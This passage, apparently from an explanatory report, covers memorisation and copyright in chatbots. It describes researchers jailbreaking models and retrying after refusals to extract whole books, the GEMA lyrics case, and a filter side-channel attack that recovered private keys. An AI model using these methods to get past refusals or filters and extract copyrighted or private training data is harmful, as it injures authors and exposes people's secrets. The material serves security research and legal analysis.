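| Model | Attempts to find a jailbreak | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
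| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less, but even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after training had ended for all four models, and none could continue its opening.

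The table is not a safety ranking of the four products, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model to get as much text as possible and mostly report the single best run. They also chose mainly books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily, so the results do not show how much of an average book a commercial model would reproduce.

### What stopped the copying

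The products also differed in how they stopped. In early tests, Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to Google's documentation on guardrails against reciting copyrighted material, which is the study's clearest sign of an output filter. The researchers could mostly avoid these empty replies by changing the settings and the wording of their requests.

In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 responded with refusals and never got past the first chapter of any book. But it sometimes carried out a request that it had refused earlier. The researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. This took more effort and more of the original book, but it confirmed that the model had memorised passages it had not produced in the main experiments. Refusals that sometimes fail have the same weakness as random sampling, because an attacker can keep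 trying.

The only book Grok refused to continue was *1984*, at the 24th request. Claude refused the opening request until the researchers found a jailbreak. After that, its refusals depended on the generation settings, and it did not refuse with the final settings.

All four interfaces let the researchers set the temperature to zero, which is in effect greedy decoding, so the tests ran without any protection from random sampling. A company that relied on a higher temperature as a defence would have to stop its customers from changing it.

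All four models also produced thousands of words that reused the books' characters, plots and themes without copying the text. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* but still wrote a scene in which the same characters meet the same fate. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure this systematically, but it fits the laboratory finding that blocking literal copies does not stop models from reusing characters and plots.

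The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice, and the paper mentions no reply from xAI. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chatbot, although the paper does not link this to the findings. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

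### Altered song lyrics in GEMA v OpenAI

A German court case provides evidence from much simpler requests. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to the judgment of the Munich Regional Court (LG München I), *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the lyrics had been in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of each song, with web search turned off, and it returned altered versions.

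The law firm Bird & Bird reports in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* that the court found substantial parts of the lyrics almost word for word in the outputs. Some outputs contained invented text, but the songs remained recognisable. OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked these outputs by testing their prompts several times and by using custom versions of the chatbot set up as experts on lyrics. The court held that simple questions do not amount to provocation. OpenAI's appeal was pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de.

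GEMA and OpenAI disagreed about what caused the alterations in the lyrics. GEMA argued that the model had memorised the lyrics perfectly and that random sampling had introduced the errors. It added that the model gave each memorised word a probability close to 1, so the randomness mostly affected the chatbot's opening and closing remarks. OpenAI replied that its technology has no separate decoding step after the model, and that the outputs were too inconsistent to prove that the model contained a fixed copy.

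GEMA's two claims can both be true. If a lyric has 300 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, random sampling will change about three of them, and the song will still be easy to recognise. But a model that had memorised the lyric imperfectly could make the same three errors without any randomness, so it is impossible to tell from the altered outputs alone whether random sampling caused the errors.

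Whatever caused them, the errors in the lyrics did not protect the songwriters. GEMA treated the errors as a further harm because ChatGPT attributed the altered lyrics to the real songwriters. A defence that changes a few words in a copied text could cause the same misattribution.

According to the judgment, OpenAI's API could also return token probabilities calculated before temperature and sampling. A defence that changed only the temperature would therefore not have hidden these probabilities.

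The judgment also records OpenAI's statement that it adjusts a model's weights after training to prevent unwanted outputs and uses many other measures, some of them intended to stop the model from generating text that resembles its training data. OpenAI told the court that it could not rule out such text completely. The statement does not explain how any of the other measures work.

Two US rulings in June 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, provide less evidence about outputs. As Ahmed and colleagues explain, the judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. This is weak evidence about whether a filter was working, since a more thorough test might have found more text.

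### How a filter can reveal the training data

A filter built from the training data can itself leak information about that data. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) point out that if a filter blocks every passage from the training data, an attacker can be certain that any passage the product outputs was not in that data.

Confirming that a passage was in the training data takes more work, because the model may fail to produce a passage just because the passage is unlikely. If users can turn the filter off, an attacker can compare the two settings. A passage that appears only with the filter off was probably in the training data. If the filter is always on, the attacker can write a prompt that makes the passage by far the most likely continuation. If the model still does not produce it, the filter is the most likely reason.

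False alarms offer little protection against this attack. MemFree's false-alarm rate is 1%, so if an attacker can test three n-grams from a passage separately and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are false alarms is one in a million.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried the attack on Copilot. They selected changes made over time to tqdm, a popular open-source library, and checked which ones Copilot would produce with its filter on. It could produce all the tested code written after October 2021, but much less of the older code. They concluded that GitHub probably last collected its training data in October 2021, which matched the date for other OpenAI models of the time. However, the test dates the data the filter uses, so it dates the training data only if both came from the same collection.

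The filter can reveal even text that the model has not memorised, because the filter holds an exact record of that text. In another experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues added a filter to GPT-Neo models and recovered hundreds of private cryptographic keys from the training data. An attacker who knows how a secret begins can guess the next token and use the filter's response to confirm each correct guess.

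Such a filter can also undo a differential privacy guarantee. Suppose a model would produce a certain sentence 10% of the time, but the filter reduces that probability to zero whenever a particular patient's record is in the data. No value of $\varepsilon$ can cover that change on its own, so $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.1, far above any value considered private.

GitHub's current design probably carries less of this risk. Its filter compares suggestions with an index of public repositories, so a match mainly reveals that the code is or was public on GitHub, which anyone could have found by searching. A similar filter built from a hospital's patient records would be much riskier, because every blocked sentence would be a clue about a patient.

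### Why outsiders cannot identify the defence

Different safeguards can produce the same visible behaviour, and so can ordinary faults:

| What the user sees | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| An empty reply | An output filter or a server error |
| A refusal | Training, or a separate filter that replaces the model's answer |
| A passage with a few changed words | Random sampling, imperfect memorisation, blocked tokens or altered logits |
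| An unrelated continuation | A successful defence, or a passage that the model never memorised |

To tell these apart, a researcher would need to run the same model with and without the safeguard. Copilot's blocking option allows this comparison, but Ahmed and colleagues had no such switch for the four models they tested. Token probabilities would also help if the interface returned the model's original values.

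Companies also change their products without publishing every change, so a later test may measure a different model, a different filter or both. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from its chatbot in Germany by the time the Munich court ruled on it. If a newer version reproduces less of its training data, outsiders cannot tell whether the company improved its filter, trained the model to refuse more often or removed duplicates from the data.

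### Noise and logit methods in products

GitHub's documentation, OpenAI's description of its safeguards in the Munich judgment and the study by Ahmed and colleagues describe comparison with an index, refusals, changes to the weights after training and a guardrail against recitation whose workings are unknown. None of these sources identifies a provider that uses the noise or logit methods from the research literature to prevent copying. GitHub has not published its exact algorithm, but Ippolito and colleagues presume that it resembles a filter that checks for copied sequences.

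Providers may still use such methods without saying so. A small change to the logits would be almost impossible to detect from outside, because a user would see only slightly different wording. Commercial chatbots commonly sample at random, but mainly to vary their answers.
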